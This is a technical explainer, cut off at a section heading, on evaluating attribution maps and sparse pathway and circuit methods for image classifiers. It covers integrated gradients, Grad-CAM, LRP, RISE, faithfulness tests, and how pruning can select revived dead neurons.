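# Evaluating sparse circuit and attribution methods on image classifiers

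## Pathways, circuits, attribution maps and the datasets they are tested on

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, for instance 500 species of bird. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through long chains of simple arithmetic, using weights, often millions of them, learned from labelled examples. Nobody can tell from the weights why the network classified one photograph as a song sparrow and another as a fox sparrow, so researchers have built two kinds of tool to explain such results. Attribution methods produce an *attribution map*, which scores every pixel or region of the image by its contribution to the output. Pathway and circuit methods pick out a small set of the network's units or connections as responsible for the output.

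Circuit and attribution methods always return an explanation, and it often looks reasonable. It is hard to tell how *faithful* the explanation is, that is, how closely it reflects what the network computes.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across these grids. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under each filter by the filter's weights and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. Each filter produces one such grid, called a *channel* or *feature map*. The next layer's filters run over all of these channels together, so deeper channels can respond to combinations of earlier features. Early channels can respond to edges and colours, and channels near the end to something like a bird's eye.

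*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 channels and the rest with 256, followed by a layer of 4,096 units and a final layer of 1,000 units, one for each class. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard test networks in this literature, are deeper versions of the same design.

Between layers sits a simple nonlinear step, usually the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In the notation of Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, layer $i$ computes

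$$z^i = \theta^i a^{i-1} + b^i, \qquad a^i = \max(0, z^i),$$

where $\theta^i$ and $b^i$ are the layer's weights and biases and $a^i$ holds its *activations*, the numbers it hands on. A neuron whose activation is zero on the image at hand is a *dead neuron* for that image. It may well be active on the next one.

The final layer's raw outputs are the *logits*, one number $S_c$ per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

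$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}.$$

A class's probability depends on the logits of the other classes as well as its own. If a classifier with two classes gives sparrow a logit of 4 and finch a logit of 2, the probability of sparrow is 0.88. Lowering the finch logit to 0 raises that probability to 0.98, although the evidence for a sparrow hasn't changed. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used logits when they wanted to isolate a single class. Many attribution methods do the same, but the tests used to evaluate them often track the probability.

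Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. *Attention heads* move information between patches, and *MLP blocks* (small neural networks) process each patch separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, which all later components take as input. Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can change what one component passes to one later component and leave the rest alone.

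### The families of attribution method

The oldest family uses **input gradients**. Close to a given image, a linear function of the pixels approximates the network's class score, and its weights show how much each pixel counts. These weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and computing them takes only one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of the derivative at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour values and drew the result as a map.

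A derivative, however, measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be a poor guide to what a pixel contributes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would mark $x$ as irrelevant, even though it is the function's only input.

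Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, adds up gradients along a straight line from a *reference value* $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For images they recommend a black picture as the reference. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the flat example, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. Circuit researchers use the same word for something unrelated. In practice the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

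**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over all positions in channel $A^k$ to get a weight for that channel, then forms the weighted sum of the channels and discards negative values:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

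Here $y^c$ is the logit and $Z$ is the number of positions. The map has the resolution of that layer, which for VGG is 14 by 14, and software stretches it to fit the image. On the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM can locate a bird more easily than the stripe above its eye.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) redistributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a small network in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 are inputs, 4, 5 and 6 form a middle layer, and 7 is the output. If neurons 4, 5 and 6 send 3, 2 and −1 to neuron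 7, its output is 4. They then receive relevances of 3, 2 and −1, which they split among the inputs in the same way, so the input relevances also total 4.

Conservation alone guarantees little. Bach and colleagues themselves construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. LRP is a set of constraints with many solutions, and the variants in use can give different maps.

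**Masking methods** need no access to the network's insides. They hide parts of the image and record what happens to the score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image $I$ by many random masks $M_n$ and average the masks, weighting each by the score $f$ that the masked image receives:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\cdot N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda).$$

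RISE gives a pixel $\lambda$ a high score if the class score tends to be high when the masks leave that pixel visible. It makes each mask by enlarging and blurring a small grid of zeros and ones, because switching single pixels on and off would create far too many possible masks, and scattered pixel changes can disrupt a classifier's output by themselves. On a photograph of several sheep that ResNet-50 partly labelled "cow", the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

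### Pathways and circuits

Khakzar and colleagues define a *pathway* as a union of paths connecting a network's input to its output, and they select one for a single image. They represent it as a list of zeros and ones with an entry for every neuron, where 1 means the neuron is in the pathway. In the setting they analyse most closely, the pathway keeps 10% of VGG-16's neurons. How to choose that 10% is contentious, because a small set of neurons can reproduce the network's output even if those neurons contributed little to it originally.

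A *circuit* usually covers more than one image. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) defines a class circuit as three things together: a varied set of images that the network correctly assigns to the class, a performance measure such as accuracy, and a part of the network that preserves performance on those images. The circuit may therefore change if the images or the measure change. In the terms of *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo et al., 2020), a pathway for one image is a *local* explanation, a circuit for a class is a *semi-local* one, and an explanation of the whole network is *global*.

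Circuits also differ in whether they are made of units or connections. The toy network that Bach and colleagues drew has seven neurons and ten connections. A circuit of units consisting of neurons 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 includes all six connections among them. A circuit of connections could keep just four: 1 to 4, 2 to 5, 4 to 7 and 5 to 7. The *fraction kept* is 5/7 for the first circuit and 4/10 for the second, so fractions of units and fractions of connections are not directly comparable, even when the circuits describe nearly the same mechanism.

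Until recently, almost all circuit work on vision models selected neurons, channels or features. Żukowska and colleagues argue for selecting connections instead, because a list of important units doesn't show how information flows between them. A single neuron may also take part in several unrelated behaviours. If one neuron responds to both fur and dry grass, a circuit of units for "sheep" must include or exclude the whole neuron, whereas a circuit of connections can keep only the link that matters for sheep. However, selecting connections requires a much larger search. In a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads per layer, the number of connections grows roughly as $L^2H^2$.

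### Four datasets

*CIFAR-10* is a small dataset of 60,000 colour images in 10 classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Training a network on it takes little compute, so it is the natural choice for tests that need dozens of freshly trained networks. However, each image has only 1,024 pixels and so contains little detail for testing whether a map is accurate.

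The version of *ImageNet* from its 2013 recognition challenge, which Simonyan and colleagues used, has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The photographs vary in size, and classifiers commonly take crops of 224 by 224 pixels, which have about 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Trained ImageNet networks are free to download, so experiments that don't change the network can run at realistic scale. Experiments that require retraining are harder to run at that scale. Khakzar and colleagues needed 105 training runs for one of their tests, and used CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap for it instead of ImageNet.

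The two bird datasets require fine distinctions between species. *CUB-200-2011* has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. *Birdsnap* grew out of a digital field guide to 500 North American species. Berg, Liu and colleagues (2014) note in *Birdsnap* that sets of subcategories in such collections are often nearly indistinguishable. A small share of the dataset, 2,443 images, is used for testing, and its description on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists coordinates for 17 body parts, including the beak, crown and tail. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) reported 92.3% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 and 85.4% on Birdsnap with the help of photographs from web searches.

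Classifying bird species is a harder test for attribution methods than telling cats from trucks. A map that highlights the whole animal might be enough to explain the label "bird", but it hardly explains why the network chose one sparrow species over another that differs in the streaks on its breast. The body-part coordinates can't be used as ground truth for these explanations, because they give the location of the breast without showing whether the network used it.

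### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its central distinction applies unchanged to images. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be either one without the other.

Petsiuk and colleagues mention a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. Suppose that in a photograph of a cow in a meadow, painting out the cow leaves the "cow" score at 0.9, while painting out the grass drops it to 0.1. A map that highlights the cow is wrong about this network, but it will look right to nearly everyone and do well in the *pointing game*. This common test counts a hit whenever the map's highest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The faithful map highlights the grass,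 so it looks wrong and counts as a miss.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because these reflect what a model *should* do, and an explanation must also work for the model's mistakes.

The remaining approach is to intervene on the network and measure how its output changes. The basic intervention is *ablation*, which replaces the activation of a unit or connection with zero, an average or its value on another image. A selected part of the network is *sufficient* if it reproduces the network's behaviour with everything else ablated, and *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when the part is ablated. Both ideas also apply to pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures that other researchers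 had proposed for text: "sufficiency", which keeps only the input features that an explanation ranks highest, and "comprehensiveness", which removes them. Circuit papers often test necessity under the name "completeness". This is unrelated to completeness in integrated gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.

Sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two internal signals, both equal to 1 on some image, and a signal is removed by setting it to zero. Each signal is sufficient but not necessary, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two, each signal is necessary but not sufficient, because removing either one changes the output to zero. A circuit paper that reports only one of the two tests therefore does not show whether the circuit has the other property.

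Żukowska and colleagues define a faithful circuit by sufficiency alone. With $\mathcal{M}_T(E)$ for the full network's performance on task $T$ and $\mathcal{M}_T(E_C)$ for the circuit's, they require

$$\mathcal{M}_T(E) - \mathcal{M}_T(E_C) \le \epsilon.$$

The full network passes trivially, so the number means little unless the fraction of the network kept is reported with it. The condition is also one-sided, so a circuit that classifies better than the original network passes even though it behaves differently.

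### Why every test is indirect

An ordinary trained network has no correct attribution map to check a method against. This is partly because nobody has worked out the network's true computation, but the problem remains even when the function is completely known. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives each input a credit of ½ when the reference is $(0, 0)$, but gives all the credit to $x_2$ when the reference is $(1, 0)$. Both results are correct, because each attributes the change in output from a different reference.

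The choice of method also changes the attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$ with a reference of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, splits the credit evenly. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". So two maps of the same photograph can disagree, as they often do, without either being defective.

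Experiments that alter the image are also ambiguous. If the class score collapses when the pixels that a map ranks highest are blacked out, the map may have found the important pixels, or the network may never have been trained on images with blacked-out regions. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of altering the image from faults in the network and faults in the attribution method.

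They instead wrote down properties that any good method should have and derived the method from them. One is *sensitivity*: if an input differs from the reference in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must get some credit. Another is *implementation invariance*, which requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients fail the first, as the flat example shows, and by their account LRP fails the second. They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a fuller list of properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to published counterexamples to that claim as stated and supplies four new sets of axioms, each of which does single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

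Proofs like these establish what a formula does on every network, but not whether black is the right reference for a photograph of a crow. Implementation invariance is also hard to reconcile with the study of pathways and circuits. Two networks with identical outputs may reach them by different internal routes, and a method that must treat the two networks alike cannot tell those routes apart. This is useful for finding which pixels matter to the function, but it hides the differences that matter for explaining how a particular network computes it.

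Researchers have no correct explanation to compare a map or circuit against, so they test what should follow if it is faithful. Deleting a faithful map's top pixels should lower the score, and the network should still work when everything outside a faithful circuit is ablated. Researchers can also build a task or network for which the correct explanation is known from the start, but this artificial case may behave unlike a real one. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful.

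## How sparse pathways are chosen, and when pruning chooses the wrong one

One way to find a pathway is to delete neurons for as long as the network's output stays the same. Engineers use this method, called *pruning*, on both neurons and weights to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. But the pruned network can be a misleading explanation of the original, because deleting some neurons changes what the others do.

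### The pruning objective and its relaxation

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the output on image $x$, let $a$ be the list of all $N$ activations, and let the mask $m$ be the pathway's list of zeros and ones. Khakzar and colleagues write the *pruning objective* as

$$\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N} \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m\odot a)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\kappa$ caps the number of neurons kept. Lowering $\kappa$ until the outputs start to differ gives the smallest set of neurons that leaves the output unchanged. There are $2^N$ possible masks, so nobody can try them all on a network of realistic size.

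In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the yes-or-no mask with adjustable gates. They call the method *distillation guided routing*. Each channel gets a gate, a number that multiplies its activations before the next layer receives them, and the network's weights stay fixed. For each image, the method looks for the gates $\Lambda$ that minimise

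$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma\sum_k \|\lambda_k\|_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0,$$

where $\lambda_k$ holds the gates of layer $k$. The first term is the cross-entropy between the full network's class probabilities and the gated network's, which is lowest when the two agree. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the gates and tends to push the unhelpful ones all the way to zero. Wang and colleagues ruled out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's activations.

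All gates start at 1. The method takes 30 gradient steps on a single image and returns the gates with the lowest loss among the steps that left the top class unchanged. It doesn't need the correct label, so it can explain the network's mistakes too. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, it kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels. Two simpler procedures, which pruned 2% at a time by the size of weights or activations and stopped once the top class changed, kept about 89%. Top-1 accuracy was identical to the full network's because the method preserves the top class, and top-5 accuracy fell from 89.99% to 88.54%.

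These pathways also seemed meaningful. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of pathway channels with the largest gates (0.13% of all channels) in the full network, top-1 accuracy fell by about 34 points. Switching off the whole pathway reduced it to nearly zero. Grouping photographs of tench by their gates put side views of the fish and fish held by anglers in separate groups. For images subtly altered to fool the network, the gates in deep layers resembled those of the class the network now predicted.

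None of this establishes that the intact network produced its output through the selected channels.

### The same output through a silent neuron

A network with four neurons is enough to show the problem. It has one input, $x = 1$, and two layers:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1),\quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2a_2).$$

The output is $b_1 + b_2$. In the intact network, $b_2$ receives $1 - 2 = -1$, so it outputs 0 and the whole output comes from $b_1$.

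| Neurons removed | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Removing $a_2$ takes away the negative input that kept $b_2$ inactive. If $b_1$ is also removed, $b_2$ replaces it and the output is still 1. The pathways $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and $\{a_1, b_2\}$ therefore satisfy the pruning objective equally well. Each keeps half of the neurons and reproduces the output exactly, and no smaller set could, because the output needs a neuron in each layer. Yet $b_2$ contributed nothing to the original output. Khakzar and colleagues call a pathway like $\{a_1, b_2\}$ undesirable, an artificial construct that does not reflect how the network originally encoded the image.

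Testing for necessity doesn't expose the error either. Deleting both $a_1$ and $b_2$ from the intact network brings the output to zero, but only because $a_1$ is gone. The wrong pathway is therefore both sufficient and necessary as a set, and only deleting $b_2$ separately, which changes nothing, reveals that it isn't needed. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when they deleted whole pathways, but this could have happened even if those pathways included unneeded components like $b_2$.

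### Scoring neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose scoring every neuron while the network is still intact, then keeping those with the highest scores. The natural score is the change in output when one neuron is set to zero, its *marginal contribution*. Computing this exactly takes a separate run for each neuron, so their first rule, **NeuronMCT** (marginal contribution, Taylor), estimates it from the gradient:

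$$c_j = \left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j}\right| \approx \big|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x;\, a_j \leftarrow 0)\big|.$$

**NeuronIntGrad** applies integrated gradients to the activations of a layer instead of the pixels, with zero as the reference value:

$$c_j = a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\,d\alpha.$$

The experiments approximate the integral in 50 steps. Within a layer, the scores sum to the change in output when the whole layer is set to zero. Because of this property, Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons from all layers in a single list and keep, for example, the top 10%. But a wide early layer's total is spread across far more neurons than a narrow late layer's, so a single cutoff can favour late layers.

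In the four-neuron network, both rules select the original route. The output rises one for one with $b_1$, and with $a_1$ through $b_1$, so both neurons score $1 \times 1 = 1$. The activation of $b_2$ is zero, so its score is zero whatever its gradient. The score of $a_2$ is also zero, because its only connection leads to a dead neuron and its gradient is therefore zero.

The zero for $a_2$ is harder to justify. Removing $a_2$ alone raises the output from 1 to 2, so its exact marginal contribution is 1, the same as that of $a_1$ and $b_1$. NeuronMCT misses this because it relies on a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, and $b_2$ is a full unit below its threshold. NeuronIntGrad misses it because it scales $a_1$ and $a_2$ up together, and $b_2$ stays off throughout. The rules find the right pathway here, but they omit the neuron that keeps the other pathway inactive.

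### Counting dead neurons in VGG-16

Khakzar and colleagues measured how often pruning selects dead neurons in a real network. They extracted pathways from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, keeping 10% of the neurons, and counted how many of the selected neurons were dead before any pruning.

One greedy pruning algorithm was deliberately designed to fail. It scores neurons as NeuronMCT does, removes those with the lowest scores and recomputes the scores after each removal. It never removes a neuron whose score is zero, so it keeps dead neurons, some of which become active as it removes the active neurons around them. About 69% of the neurons it selected had originally been dead, compared with about 8% for distillation guided routing with gates started at 1. The contribution rules select no dead neurons as long as the cutoff is above zero.

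The 69% proves that such pathways exist in a full-sized network, but it is weak evidence about ordinary pruning because the algorithm was set up to find them. A random selection would also contain many dead neurons if much of the network is dead on a typical image. The 8% is more informative because it comes from the method researchers had actually used, and it is modest. The zero for the contribution rules follows from their formulas, so it isn't evidence that they find the right pathway.

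When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the routing method drifted much further from the originally active neurons. The four-neuron network suggests why. If every neuron has a gate and all gates start at 1, $b_2$ is dead, so changing its gate has no effect on the output. Only the L1 penalty acts on the gate, pushing it down. By the time the gate on $a_2$ has fallen far enough to let $b_2$ revive, $b_2$'s own gate has also fallen, and $b_1$ is already supplying the output. With random gates, $b_2$ is alive at the start whenever the gate on $a_1$ is more than twice the gate on $a_2$, which happens in a quarter of draws. The optimiser then treats $b_2$ like any other active neuron.

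Wang and colleagues mention the starting value of 1 only as an implementation detail, but Khakzar and colleagues think it explains why the published pathways looked meaningful. Pathways from the version that starts at 1 overlapped considerably with those from NeuronIntGrad. But Khakzar and colleagues report on their poster that pathways from different pruning methods generally did not overlap, so many different pathways must satisfy the objective.

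They also generated images that maximised the output with only a given pathway in use. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of neurons kept, the contribution-based pathways produced recognisable figs. Pruned pathways produced images close to noise, except for those from routing with gates started at 1. For a photograph of a bird, the neuron that the contribution rules ranked highest in the last convolutional layer responded to birds' eyes. These results are consistent with the dead-neuron counts, although they depend on whether a person finds the images plausible.

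### Local linearity and the pathway gradient

A pathway consists of neurons, but most users want to know about pixels. Khakzar and colleagues relate the pathway to pixels using the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a fixed set of active neurons (the *activation pattern*), each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero, so the whole network is a linear function of the pixels. This function holds until the image changes enough to turn a neuron on or off.

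Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, worked out how far away the nearest switch is. Within a piece, the input $z_j$ to each neuron's ReLU is itself linear in the pixels. It reaches zero on a flat surface whose distance from the image is $|z_j|$ divided by the length of its gradient. The closest of these surfaces sets the radius within which the activation pattern is certain to hold:

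$$\hat\epsilon_x = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2}.$$

Khakzar and colleagues apply this formula to a modified network $\hat\Phi$, in which the pathway's neurons work as usual and every other neuron is fixed at its activation on the original image. They prove that if all the pathway's neurons are active on that image, $\hat\Phi$ is linear within some ball around it. The fixed neurons can't switch, and because they keep their original activations, every pathway neuron receives its original input at that image, so $z_j > 0$ still holds. A pathway neuron whose gradient is zero cannot be the first to switch. For any other to switch first, the input must move at least $z_j/\|\nabla_x z_j\|_2 > 0$, and the smallest of these finitely many distances is also positive. Pathways chosen by the contribution rules meet the condition because dead neurons score zero.

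The theorem is correct but weaker than it sounds, because its proof requires only that $z_j \ne 0$. A dead neuron with an input of −1 stays dead when that input changes slightly, so a pathway containing it is locally linear too. The intact network is also locally linear unless the image puts some neuron exactly on its threshold, yet the poster by Khakzar and colleagues describes the original network as not locally linear.

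In practice, the linear pieces are tiny. In an ordinary four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues found a median radius of 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a sixth of one grey level in a single pixel. All 10,000 test images lay in different linear pieces. Training the network to have larger pieces raised the median radius to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy. The theorem for pathways gives no such figure. Replacing neurons with constants leaves fewer neurons that can switch on or off as the input changes, but it also changes the gradients of the remaining neurons, so it doesn't guarantee a larger radius.

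The **pathway gradient** is the gradient of $\hat\Phi$ with respect to the pixels. Constants pass no gradient back, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\hat\Phi^{\top} = \theta^{L+1} D^L \theta^L \cdots D^1\theta^1,$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $D^i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer $i$ that is both active and in the pathway, and a 0 for every other neuron. Computing the map takes a backward pass that blocks the gradient at every unselected neuron. If the pathway is the whole network, the result is the plain input gradient that Simonyan and colleagues used. In the four-neuron network, the pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ has gradient 1. The pathway $\{a_1, b_2\}$ has gradient 0, because fixing $a_2$ at its original value keeps $b_2$ dead. Khakzar and colleagues kept 10% of neurons for VGG-16 and 30% for ResNet-50.

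They give two reasons for scoring neurons before pixels. Deleting one pixel from an image of a bird hardly affects a classifier, because the surrounding pixels carry the same information, whereas a neuron responds to a whole group of related pixels. They also consider zero a better reference value for a neuron than black is for a pixel, since a black pixel may be part of the picture. In tests that removed pixels and retrained networks, the resulting maps outperformed those made by applying the same two formulas directly to pixels. Randomising the network's weights also changed the maps.

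### What a zero activation can mean

The argument for using zero as the reference assumes that a positive activation means a feature is present and a zero means it is absent. In support, Khakzar and colleagues prove that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero among the neurons of its layer. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero, and a dead neuron is already at zero, so removing it changes nothing, whichever other neurons are present. But this result follows from choosing zero as the reference, so it can't justify that choice.

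A neuron's contribution depends on the reference its activation is compared with. In the flat example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the single neuron's activation falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. At $x = 2$ the neuron is dead and both contribution rules assign it zero, although the drop in its activation accounts for the entire rise in the output. Restoring the activation to 1, its value at $x = 0$, would return the output to 0.

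Real classifiers contain neurons that respond to missing features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers its activation. A neuron can do this if it has a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a positive input from elsewhere. In the case of $b_2$, $a_1$ supplies the positive input and $a_2$ suppresses it. $b_2$ is silent because $a_2$ is active, even though the feature that would excite $b_2$ is present.

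To look for such neurons in networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in the final layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image, using either a random patch or one that activated the channel least. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while the least activating patches lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with random patches and to 0.03 with the least activating ones. The random patches had similar visible edges, so the damage from pasting can't explain most of the larger drop.

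They also found that features of one dog breed suppressed some ResNet-50 channels that responded to a similar breed. For example, Leonberger features suppressed a channel important to the border collie. The evidence is a set of illustrative channels, so it is unclear how common the pattern is. If bird classifiers work the same way, part of the evidence for one sparrow species may be that neurons responding to another are inactive, and a pathway restricted to active neurons would omit that evidence.

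A neuron with no excitation and a neuron under strong suppression both output zero after a ReLU, and they differ only in their values before it. A neuron that is dead on an image passed on no positive signal, but its preferred feature may still have been present, and its zero output may still have mattered to the network's output.

### When a revived neuron is a fault

Whether a revived neuron makes a pathway wrong depends on what the pathway is supposed to show. The pathway $\{a_1, b_2\}$ misdescribes how the network produced its output on this image, because $b_2$ was off, but it correctly identifies two neurons that suffice to produce an output of 1.

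In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for interventions in general. They call a unit, direction or subcircuit a *hidden pathway* if it is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour under an intervention. In one of their examples, a small ReLU network with three hidden units separates class A from class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of B changes its classification to A, which appears to confirm that the network relies on this difference. But for one of the two B examples, the change works entirely through the third unit, which is inactive on every natural example of either class. They conclude that the harm depends on the claim being made, and that no list of harmless cases could serve for every claim.

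Whether a neuron belongs in a circuit also depends on which other images activate it. A neuron that is inactive on one photograph of a kingfisher contributes nothing to the pathway for that photograph, but if it fires on another where a branch hides the beak, it may belong in a circuit for the class. Including a neuron that is inactive on every natural image can't be justified this way.

Pruning can also distort a pathway without reviving any dead neurons. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.01u - v)$, with $u = v = 1$. Its activation is 0.01, so it is alive, and removing $v$ raises the activation to 1.01. The dead-neuron count would miss this, although pruning has changed the neuron's role almost as much as that of $b_2$. The gates in distillation guided routing can go up to 10, so they can amplify channels as well as silence them. Comparing the surviving neurons' activations before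 and after pruning would catch both problems.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe a related difficulty in language models with methods that learn which part of a network's internal state to copy from one input to another. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. In one published case, copying a single direction scored 109.8% on a measure of sentiment, while copying the whole state scored exactly 100%. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Similarly, the four-neuron network outputs 2 with $a_1$ but not $a_2$, and 1 with both.

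Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects. Distillation guided routing and the pruning objective already target the network's own output. This keeps the output the right size, but $\{a_1, b_2\}$ matches it perfectly and is still the wrong pathway.

### Networks without ReLU

The dead-neuron argument applies to VGG-16 and ResNet-50 because ReLU outputs exact zeros. Vision transformers generally use smooth activation functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero and may be negative. In the vision transformer that Hesse and colleagues tested, the average activation was −0.14 even on each neuron's 100 most activating images. The least activating patches lowered it to −0.24, while random patches lowered it to −0.18. Patches can therefore suppress neurons in this model too, but zero no longer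 marks the point at which a neuron is off. For activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, Hesse and colleagues warn that it isn't clear which sign means a feature is absent.

NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad can still be computed in such networks, since they need only activations and gradients. A neuron at exactly zero still scores zero, but there may be hardly any of these, so the guarantee against selecting inactive neurons may exclude almost none. The local linearity proof fails because smooth activation functions are not piecewise linear, and attention adds further curvature. Even VGG-16 needs an extra condition because it uses max-pooling, which passes on the largest value in each small window. Lee and colleagues note that their method does not immediately cover this operation. The network stays linear only while the largest value in each window stays at the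 same position.

The underlying worry still applies, but to directions instead of neurons. *Activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, can go wrong even when it copies a single direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that is the sum of two unrelated ones. One differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other, a *dormant* direction, could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. Copying the combined direction changes the dormant part's value and therefore the output, although neither part affected the output in the original runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute this interpretation of the evidence. If the interpretation is right, a pathway in a transformer could depend on a revived direction even though every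 neuron in the pathway had been active from the start.

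## Tests that remove or restore pixels

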